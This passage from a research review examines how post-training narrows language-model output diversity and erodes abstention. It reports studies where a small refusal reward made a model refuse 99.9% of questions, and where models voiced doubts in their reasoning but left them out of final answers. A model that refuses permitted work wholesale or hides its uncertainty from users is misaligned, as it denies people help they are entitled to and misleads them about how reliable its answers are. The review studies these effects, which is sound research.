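GRPO resembles genetic drift only if it treats common and rare correct answers alike on average, and researchers disagree about this. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that it does. In their equations, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers has no tendency to rise or fall, and sampling noise alone eventually leaves the model with only a few solutions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, agree that small groups add noise similar to genetic drift.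 But they, like Lochab and colleagues, find that plain GRPO also systematically favours the most common correct answer, which makes it more like natural selection in which being common is an advantage.

The analyses disagree because they turn an advantage into a change in probability in different ways. If each appearance of an answer adds a fixed amount to its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, common answers gain more because they appear more often. If each step instead carries a KL penalty for moving away from the current model, the probabilities of equally rewarded answers grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same. Rad and colleagues derive both results.

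The toy experiment can distinguish between the two accounts. Under pure drift, an answer's expected share never changes, so its chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. An output that starts with 41% of the correct probability should take over 41% of the time, and would do so in five runs out of five in only about 1% of such experiments. The toy model therefore shows selection for the common answer, but this result is built into its design because each output has a separate logit. A language model computes all its answers from shared weights, so the toy experiment doesn't show which account better describes language models.

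The drift model also overestimates how quickly rare behaviours disappear. An allele with a 2% share has an 85% chance of being absent from a sample of eight and so being lost, whereas a GRPO update whose samples don't include a method only slightly lowers its probability. Even networks trained to copy samples from a previous generation don't follow pure drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) found that, among these, networks generating sequences collapsed more slowly than drift predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen.

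### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

If training removes rare solutions, a base model should do worse than its trained version on one attempt but catch up when both have many. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 7,500 problems. On the MATH-500 benchmark, GRPO raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 64.5% to 77.5%. The trained model was still slightly ahead with four attempts, 84.6% to 83.8%, but the base model led with eight, and with 256 it solved 96.2% against the trained model's 93.0%. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7% after training, though that is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

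According to Chen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues used this kind of decline to argue in 2025 that RLVR doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do. Plyusov and colleagues cite other work from that year, by Liu and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, arguing that longer or more carefully scaled reinforcement learning does widen the range of problems a model can solve.

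Chen and colleagues think the overall decline hides gains. A problem with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated p is 1/8 and pass@256 is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can keep concentrating probability on the favoured solutions. They call this overtraining. One success in eight can be luck, since a problem with p = 0.005 will occasionally produce one, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Their more careful estimate allows for this and still puts about 97% of the potential benefit in problems with no success among the eight answers.

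Two results support their interpretation. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before. They also trained only on problems where all eight answers in the current group were wrong, using a rule that makes wrong answers less likely even when none is correct. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved some of the time lowered pass@256, and the decline was larger for problems it solved more often.

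For the newly solved problems, training may have made a very rare success more common rather than created a new ability. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The change still matters in practice, because a user who can run 256 attempts now gets a solution that the same number of attempts didn't produce before training.

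Training length mattered too. Averaged over two benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for longer training, because the extra passes reused the same problems, most of which the model could already solve. A longer run with fresh, harder problems might turn out differently. Plyusov and colleagues' run with N = 2 beat its base model at both pass@1 and pass@256, so RLVR doesn't always narrow what a model can solve.

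A fall in pass@k also does not always mean that a model has lost alternative methods. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes for which they accepted only one route, and pass@k still fell early in training. The model had no alternative solutions to lose, so it must have become less likely to find the accepted route in some mazes. High pass@1 scores can mislead too. Chen and colleagues found that some of the base model's apparent errors were correct answers in the wrong place, so RLVR partly teaches a model how to present its answers to the marking program.

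### Ways to protect rare correct answers

Plyusov and colleagues' remedy, F-GRPO, reduces the weight of prompts that the model already solves often. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − X/N)^γ,

where X is the number of correct answers and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight keeps about 35% of its normal weight, and a group with one correct answer keeps about 94%. On Qwen2.5-7B with N = 8, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. It matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO with N = 32 while using a quarter of the samples.

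The base model's pass@256 was 70.5%, so F-GRPO only recovered what GRPO had lost. Much of the recovery may come simply from training less aggressively. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered the learning rate to match F-GRPO's average step, ordinary GRPO reached 69.2%. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO brought it to 72.0%, and differential smoothing, which also reweights answers, reached 73.8%. F-GRPO had the best pass@1 of the methods they compared.

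Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, addresses the indifference among correct answers by adding a penalty when the model's distribution over them is uneven. In practice, it keeps the total push that GRPO would give a group's correct answers but shifts some of it towards the less likely ones. Suppose a group has two correct answers and the model is nine times as likely to produce one as the other. GRPO gives each answer half of the push. At the penalty strength Lochab and colleagues used, UCPO gives 42% to the common answer and 58% to the rare one.

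On Qwen2.5-7B, UCPO raised average pass@64 over five benchmarks from 68.4% to 73.2%, with pass@1 almost unchanged at 33.9%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@64 rose by 3.5 points, but pass@1 fell by two points. Correct solutions also shared fewer equations with one another. A general entropy bonus was less reliable because it rewards variety among wrong answers as much as among correct ones. In the toy model, strengthening that bonus kept probability balanced among the three correct outputs but also moved probability to incorrect ones.

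Inverse-probability scaling is the name Sinha and colleagues give to their division of rewards by outcome probability, which they estimate from the group. They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known, finite list of valid answers, and measured how much of the list the trained model could produce:

| Puzzle type | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
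| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetics | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the method needs outcomes that a program can recognise and count. With groups of four, where the counts are very coarse, it recovered only 17.6% of the causal graphs. It also preserves variety in outcomes but not in the routes to them. In a grid world with two equally good destinations, the trained model kept visiting both but settled on a few paths to each. If a mathematics problem has one correct result, the method would therefore do nothing to preserve a second way of reaching it.

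F-GRPO, UCPO and inverse-probability scaling all use answers sampled from the current model, so they cannot directly reinforce a method that never appears in those samples. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues address this with a forward KL penalty that uses samples from the initial model as a kind of rehearsal. They report better pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries, and less forgetting on other tasks. A behaviour that was already very rare in the initial model would still need a large sample to appear.

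### From solution methods to dispositions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. None of the experiments measured a disposition such as candour, so extending the argument to one is an inference. Suppose a model points out a doubtful step in 2% of its correct solutions. If the grading program checks only the final result, solutions with and without the warning earn the same reward, so the training objective does not favour keeping the warning.

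A disposition can appear on any prompt, however, so it is somewhat better protected than a rare solution to one problem. Lochab and colleagues trained on 64 prompts at a time with eight answers each, or 512 answers per batch. At a rate of 2%, about ten of those answers would contain a warning, even though most groups would have none. If the model learns the habit across prompts, it is unlikely to lose it just because many groups contain no warning. The habit is at greater risk if warnings tend to appear in wrong solutions, because GRPO would then give them negative advantages on average and the model would learn to leave them out.

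## How much variety and creativity is lost, and at which stage of training?

Given the mechanisms described so far, preference training and reinforcement learning should narrow what a model writes, but we can't tell from the mechanisms alone how much narrowing a user will notice, or how much SFT has already caused before any reward is used. Finding out requires sending the same prompts to every intermediate version of one model. The developers of Olmo 3 released those versions, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared them in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

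### Four measures of variety

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and scored each set of 16 in four ways. The simplest score counts distinct word sequences. If the answers contain T sequences of a given length, U of them different, and the model's vocabulary has V entries, the score is

U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T)).

The denominator is the average number of different items that T random draws from V would produce, which corrects for answer length. The study averages the score over sequence lengths of one to five tokens. The score's weakness is that one idea worded ten ways can score as well as ten different ideas.

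Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers, so a set of identical answers scores 0. But embeddings also respond to topic, format and tone. A wrong answer also adds as much distance as an original one.

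The study measures logical disagreement with a classifier that estimates how likely one answer is to imply another and how likely the two are to contradict each other. The score is 1 minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. The score can separate two answers that use the same vocabulary but reach opposite conclusions, but it can't distinguish a range of views from confusion. Because the classifier was trained on single sentences, the study compares sentences that appear in the same position in each answer, so two answers that make the same points in a different order may look unrelated.

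The Vendi score converts embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, it takes the K × K table of similarities, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ. The score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The Vendi score ranges from 1 for sixteen identical answers to 16 for sixteen wholly unrelated ones. Two unrelated answers, each repeated eight times, score 2. If the embedding model instead gives the two answers a similarity of 0.7, perhaps because both are short poems about time, the score drops to about 1.5. Because the Vendi score and embedding distance use the same similarities, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

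None of these measures is good at detecting the loss of a minority behaviour. With 15 answers of one kind and one unrelated answer, the Vendi score is 1.26, so removing the unrelated answer lowers it by only 0.26. A behaviour with a 1% probability will be absent from 85% of sets of 16 answers. The results below therefore describe a model's common answers better than its rarest ones.

### Where Olmo 3 narrows

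The study covers 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from one base model. Three belong to the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Six more versions, called RL-Zero, apply reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested all of them on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and contested questions, mostly with about 500 prompts per task. They scored only the final answers, leaving out the reasoning.

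The table shows how embedding distance changed, as a share of the base model's distance and averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct training started from the Think model after SFT, when only 38% of the base model's variety was left. Instruct SFT raised this to 62%, and the −38% shown for that stage is the remaining gap to the base model. DPO then removed nearly all of the gain.

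Earlier researchers mostly attributed the loss of variety to particular training methods. Kirk and colleagues (2023) reported that RLHF reduced variety compared with SFT, and O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. In Olmo 3, two model lines trained with the same methods in the same order lose variety at different stages, so the method alone can't explain where the loss occurs.

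The training data may explain this. If the example answers used for SFT resemble one another, a model that learns them perfectly will give equally similar answers. The Think examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources, including several generations of GPT models. After SFT, Think had little variety left for DPO to remove, but Instruct still had more.

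The two lines differ in more than the number of sources, though. Instruct SFT removed the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, and the Instruct line also used different DPO pairs. Karouzos and colleagues tested one of these differences by making the Think models answer without reasoning. They conclude that this recovered no variety, so the narrowing must be in the weights and not in the format. Their results support this for mathematics, code and contested questions, but not for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of online posts to summarise, answering without reasoning doubled the final Think model's distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, beating a reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so much of the recovered variety probably came from poor summaries.

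The changes behind these averages also differed widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, DPO restored 21% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. In the Think line, reinforcement learning slightly increased variety on most tasks.

Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little in what they could do, so RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless when used alone. On GSM8K they got 50% to 61% of first attempts right, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The loss of variety also depended on the kind of reward. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and the first version rewarded for working code kept 88%.

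### Better stories that resemble one another

The conflict between quality and variety is clearest in stories. When Karouzos and colleagues gave the models prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, the base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9. After full training, Think and Instruct both scored 2.6, but a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept their variety and won only about half of their comparisons.

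The wording of outputs became more varied between the base model and Think, but their meaning became less varied. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only distinct word sequences would have reported a large gain in variety.

Logical disagreement fell much less, from 1.16 to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, so the stories still describe incompatible events. They may share a tone or structure but differ in plot. The judge compares single stories, so it doesn't penalise this similarity.

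### How much of the lost variety was error?

Some of a base model's variety comes from mistakes, and losing those is desirable. To distinguish this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance between answers on six tasks that a program can grade, both for all answers and for only the correct ones. If the distance among correct answers falls too, the model has lost acceptable alternatives.

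| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers only | Reported share of real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 83% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 57–64% across three mathematics sets |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | under 10% |

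So most of the variety lost on IFEval is a real loss, whereas most of what disappeared on HumanEval was wrong answers. The percentages between these two extremes are rough. Dividing the fall in variety among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives about 62% for MBPP, well above the reported 38%, and about 91% for IFEval. The order of the tasks is the same either way.

The comparison may also understate the narrowing. The base model got fewer than one in five HumanEval attempts right, so its correct programs come mainly from the easiest problems. Those may have one obvious solution, which would make its correct programs look more alike than they would across the full set. Embeddings can also miss differences in how a program works. Diversity on MBPP fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think when measured by the grammatical structure of correct programs.

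Even when a model is accurate, real narrowing reduces how much it gains from voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 samples on GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but the pattern also held on a set of algebra problems where an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the other model gained 7.

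Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, because the questions invite common misconceptions and the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Several views in one answer

A version of the same objection applies to open questions, even though they have no list of correct answers to check against. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that training moves variety from across a model's answers into each single answer. A base model asked a disputed question five times may say yes three times and no twice, while an assistant may give nearly the same long answer each time, setting out both sides. They call the first pattern distributional pluralism, where different samples carry different views, and the second Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

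Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short controversial questions, with five answers to each. The vocabulary overlap between a model's own answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long. When GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", the base model mostly took one side, while the chat model gave "both" much more often.

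They also checked whether useful material had disappeared. For 50 open-ended questions, such as how to manage one's time better, GPT-4 rated how much of each base model answer the chat model's answer covered, and how helpful that base model answer was. Base model answers with a lot of uncovered material tended to be unhelpful. They concluded that training mostly removed irrelevant content and combined the rest into one response.

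The argument is good for questions of this kind. If a base model mentions a minority view in 5% of its answers and the assistant mentions it every time, more users will see the view. Any test that only compares answers with one another will count this improvement as a loss of variety.

The evidence is weaker on rare views. A view that appears in 2% of base answers has only about a 10% chance of turning up among five samples, so the test would usually miss its disappearance. The judge, GPT-4, is itself a post-trained assistant and may rate unusual answers as unhelpful for the same reasons that training removes them. Mentioning a view is different from arguing for it. The defence hardly applies to stories, since a writer who wants five different openings gains nothing from one opening that combines them.

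Olmo 3's results were mixed on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. The Think and Instruct lines both kept only 22% of the base model's embedding distance. Logical disagreement fell from 1.09 to 1.04 in Think and to 0.95 in Instruct, which means that, on balance, Think's answers still contradicted one another but Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their scores can't be used to identify which perspectives a model has lost.

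### Unpredictability and originality

Some tasks need varied answers because a predictable player loses. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested the base version of Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions. Three came from stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, and the fourth is the assistant made by Meta, Llama's developer.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies. The base model slightly favoured 7, and the trained models strongly favoured it. By a standard measure, the trained models' replies were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base model's, or more. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the trained models covered the range more evenly, but mainly because they avoided repeats. Truly random sequences of that length most often have three repeats, as the base model's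 did, while the trained models' sequences most often had none.

In the games, the model played against an opponent that could see its probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played paper when rock was most likely, and in hide-and-seek, it searched the most likely of seven hiding places. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

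| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The Tülu rows show where the loss happens in a second family of models. SFT accounts for slightly more of the loss than DPO in hide-and-seek, and about half as much as DPO in rock-paper-scissors. The final round of reinforcement learning makes little difference in either game. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO changed the average by only about 5%. Doing worse at these games isn't entirely bad, since West and Potts point out that a model that is good at being unpredictable could also be better at deception.

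Their poetry test was small but unusual in using human judges. Three 70-billion-parameter models, the base model and two assistants, each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. In separate contests, people compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most pleasant on none, and the most preferred on one. Preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If preference data for training looks like this, a reward model fitted to it is unlikely to learn to favour original work, even without the typicality bias already described. But with only four winning poems, the result is better evidence of a base model's best work than of its usual work, and the base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference.

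### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching to another assistant adds less variety than a user might hope, because different models often give similar answers. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests from over 70 models, and analysed 25 of the models in detail. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, a model's own answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto, beginning "Empower Your Journey", for a page about success and wealth. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

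Whether a similarity score is high depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison from the original answers, using pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. Among all same-request pairs in the original study, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Scores above 0.8 were therefore still two to three times as common among all same-request pairs as among pairs with different ideas,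 a much smaller gap than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, to which the answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the metaphor in each answer. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. Among 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% used weaving. The description of two groups was wrong, but the answers still varied little, since at least four in five in each set used the same metaphor.

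The newer models still produced 37 kinds of rarer comparison, but 26 of them never appeared as the only metaphor in an answer. They came mainly from five models that tended to list several metaphors in one reply. Lake and colleagues describe the same shift, with variety appearing within an answer instead of between answers. Among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number of different comparisons was 1.86.

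Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so people might converge on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but dropped the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the sameness comes from the original training text, from post-training, or from models learning from one another's output.

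One benchmark does include human answers. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new character names doesn't count. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs labelled by this rule, and it agreed with people on 79% of 100 new pairs. They then drew ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 models. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers as a group were more varied than those of most of the models, even though all eight worked or studied at one university.

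Larger models in a family were often less varied. Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 different answers and Llama 3.1 405B gave 3.20. To check whether the extra answers were any good, *NoveltyBench* also scores usefulness, with

(1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × n_i × u_i,

where the sum runs over the k answers in order. Here u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, n_i is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise, and p = 0.8 is the chance that the user asks for another. On this score the large Llama beat the small one, 3.39 to 2.81, so much of the small model's variety was of little use. In the Gemma 2 family the smallest model won on both counts, with 5.66 different answers against 3.03 for the largest, and a usefulness of 4.63 against 3.77.

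These models date from 2024, but the sameness has persisted. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, a group of models that includes newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average similarity within a model of 0.805, about the level Jiang and colleagues had reported.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In Olmo 3 and in the poetry contest, people or judge models preferred the less varied versions. A training method called MoDA, presented in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), suggests that this isn't inevitable. It starts from Qwen3-8B, which has already been post-trained, and gives it six numbered roles, with instructions as bare as "You are role 3". All six answer the same request. Each answer earns one reward for quality and another for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. To stop the model from earning the second reward with answers that are merely strange,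 MoDA gives it only to answers that pass a quality threshold based on the original model's own answers.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original. On a wider set of creative and scientific prompts, its embedding distance rose by 156%, and its average score on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points. Some of the distance gain comes from training to the test, since the reward and the measure are both embedding distances. The variety also depends on the numbered roles. Without them, the model returns to its standard behaviour, so people who simply type a question would see no extra variety unless the product assigned roles for them.

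## Why do models stop hedging and declining?

A loss of variety hurts most when a request has many good answers. When a question has only one right answer, or none, users need to know whether they can rely on the reply, and that depends on other dispositions. A model may abstain from a question it can't answer, hedge an answer it does give, or refuse a request because helping would do harm. Training can weaken any one of these without affecting the others, so *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests abstention and refusal on separate sets of prompts. Although the model declines in both cases, it abstains because it is uncertain and refuses because of a policy.

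### What a guess is worth

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. On 100 questions with a 5% chance of success each, a model that always guesses will average five points and 95 errors, while one that always answers "I don't know" will make no errors and score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both the training and the evaluation of language models reward guessing in this way.

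Suppose a test deducts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when p is above 50%. Instead of penalizing errors, a test can give partial credit, t, for abstaining, so that guessing scores better on average only when p is above t. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later article by the same researchers, proposes stating t in the prompt to specify how confident the model must be to answer.

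Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward scores answers thousands of times, and each time "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. In a GRPO group of eight answers with one correct, six wrong and one "I don't know", the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others has about −0.38. The update therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as each wrong answer. If every training problem has a solution, "I don't know" is never correct and so never earns a reward.

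### The hallucination tax

Song and colleagues measured how much less often models abstain after reinforcement learning, and named this loss the hallucination tax. They used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

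The three test sets consisted of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 altered competition problems that people had checked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across all four trained models and all three test sets, refusal rates after training were between 0% and 16%.

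The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, and rewarded only "I don't know" as the answer to those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a key number or making a condition vague. The table compares ordinary training with the mixed version. The last column gives the average score on five tests of solvable maths problems.

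| Model | Word problems declined | Factual questions declined | Competition problems declined | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% to 81% | 1% to 94% | 1% to 73% | 52.8% to 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% to 85% | 9% to 99% | 2% to 90% | 53.4% to 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% to 79% | 1% to 70% | 0% to 75% | 33.8% to 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% to 4% | 16% to 35% | 0% to 1% | 49.4% to 47.2% |

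The drop in accuracy varied by test. On MATH-500, the three Qwen models lost nothing and Llama lost 3 points. Losses ranged from 0 to 5 points on school arithmetic and from 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did learn to decline about 90% of the time, but only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. When that share was raised to 50%, the larger models lost more accuracy, with Qwen2.5-7B's average falling from about 55% to 45%.

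The remedy seems to require few resources, but the factual result is harder to interpret than the mathematical ones. A model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to recognise them, or it may now decline factual questions in general. The study's results can't distinguish these possibilities, because all five tests of solvable problems were mathematical. The training problems were also imperfect, since about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems failed a manual check.

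The measured drop in refusals also depends on how replies are marked. Song and colleagues counted a refusal only when the model gave the exact phrase "I don't know" as its final answer, so a model that pointed out the missing number without giving that answer failed. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) marked one Olmo 3 model's replies in two ways. A judge model classed 20% of them as abstentions, while a search for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found 1%.

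### Which stages teach abstention

Post-training can increase abstention as well as reduce it. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, starting from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, on 20 datasets covering six scenarios that call for abstention. SFT and DPO made the model abstain more often in most of these scenarios, and RLVR then reversed some of the gain. Much of the abstention that RLVR removed had therefore been added by earlier stages of post-training.

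The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention fell sharply during SFT, before any reward was involved. An example is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained few examples of this kind. If so, the lack of examples reduced abstention, as the reward does in Song and colleagues' experiment.

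Longer reasoning doesn't restore abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more problems but abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. As with the ladder problem, the model often expressed doubts in its reasoning that it left out of its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between reasoning and answers in other reasoning models.

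More recently, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models in *TIAR*, using one AbstentionBench dataset per scenario. The table shows how often each model abstained, as a percentage of the questions where it should have.

| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100 | 95.7 | 82.6 |
| The user's intent is unclear | 100 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
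| The answer depends on viewpoint | 85.7 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Context is missing | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| The question assumes something false | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| The answer may have changed | 73.2 | 35.7 | 19.6 |

Newer models have replaced all three. The samples also appear to have been small, since 85.7%, 92.9% and 100% correspond to 12, 13 and 14 questions out of 14. The missing-context row is still informative, because none of the three models declined a solvable problem in that dataset. They could have been considerably more cautious before they started declining solvable problems. The table can't show whether training lowered these rates, because the labs don't publish the intermediate versions of their models.

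### When declining pays too well

Giving "I don't know" a small reward is an obvious fix if the problem is that it earns nothing, but it can make a model refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that searches Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a fixed bonus. With no bonus, the trained model answered 49.3% of questions correctly and refused 1.7%. With a bonus of 0.05, it refused 99.9% and answered none correctly.

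By expected value, a bonus of 0.05 should make refusing worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 5%. Zhang and colleagues note that refusing is far easier than a multi-step search, so a model drifts towards it. GRPO's arithmetic may explain why such a small bonus was enough, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and the eighth is a refusal, the refusal has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, whether the bonus is 0.05 or 1. An agent that is still bad at searching produces many groups like that. Once it refuses every time, every advantage is zero and training can't bring the answers back.

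Starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 5,000 example searches made the effect much milder. With a bonus of 0.2, the model then refused to answer 23.9% of questions. Overall accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%, but accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 55.9% to 64.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions, as Song and colleagues had done, but their results varied widely. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained without SFT refused 52.2% of the test questions, while one that had been through SFT refused 1.8%. A proportion that works for one model and task may therefore cause far too many refusals, or almost none, with another.

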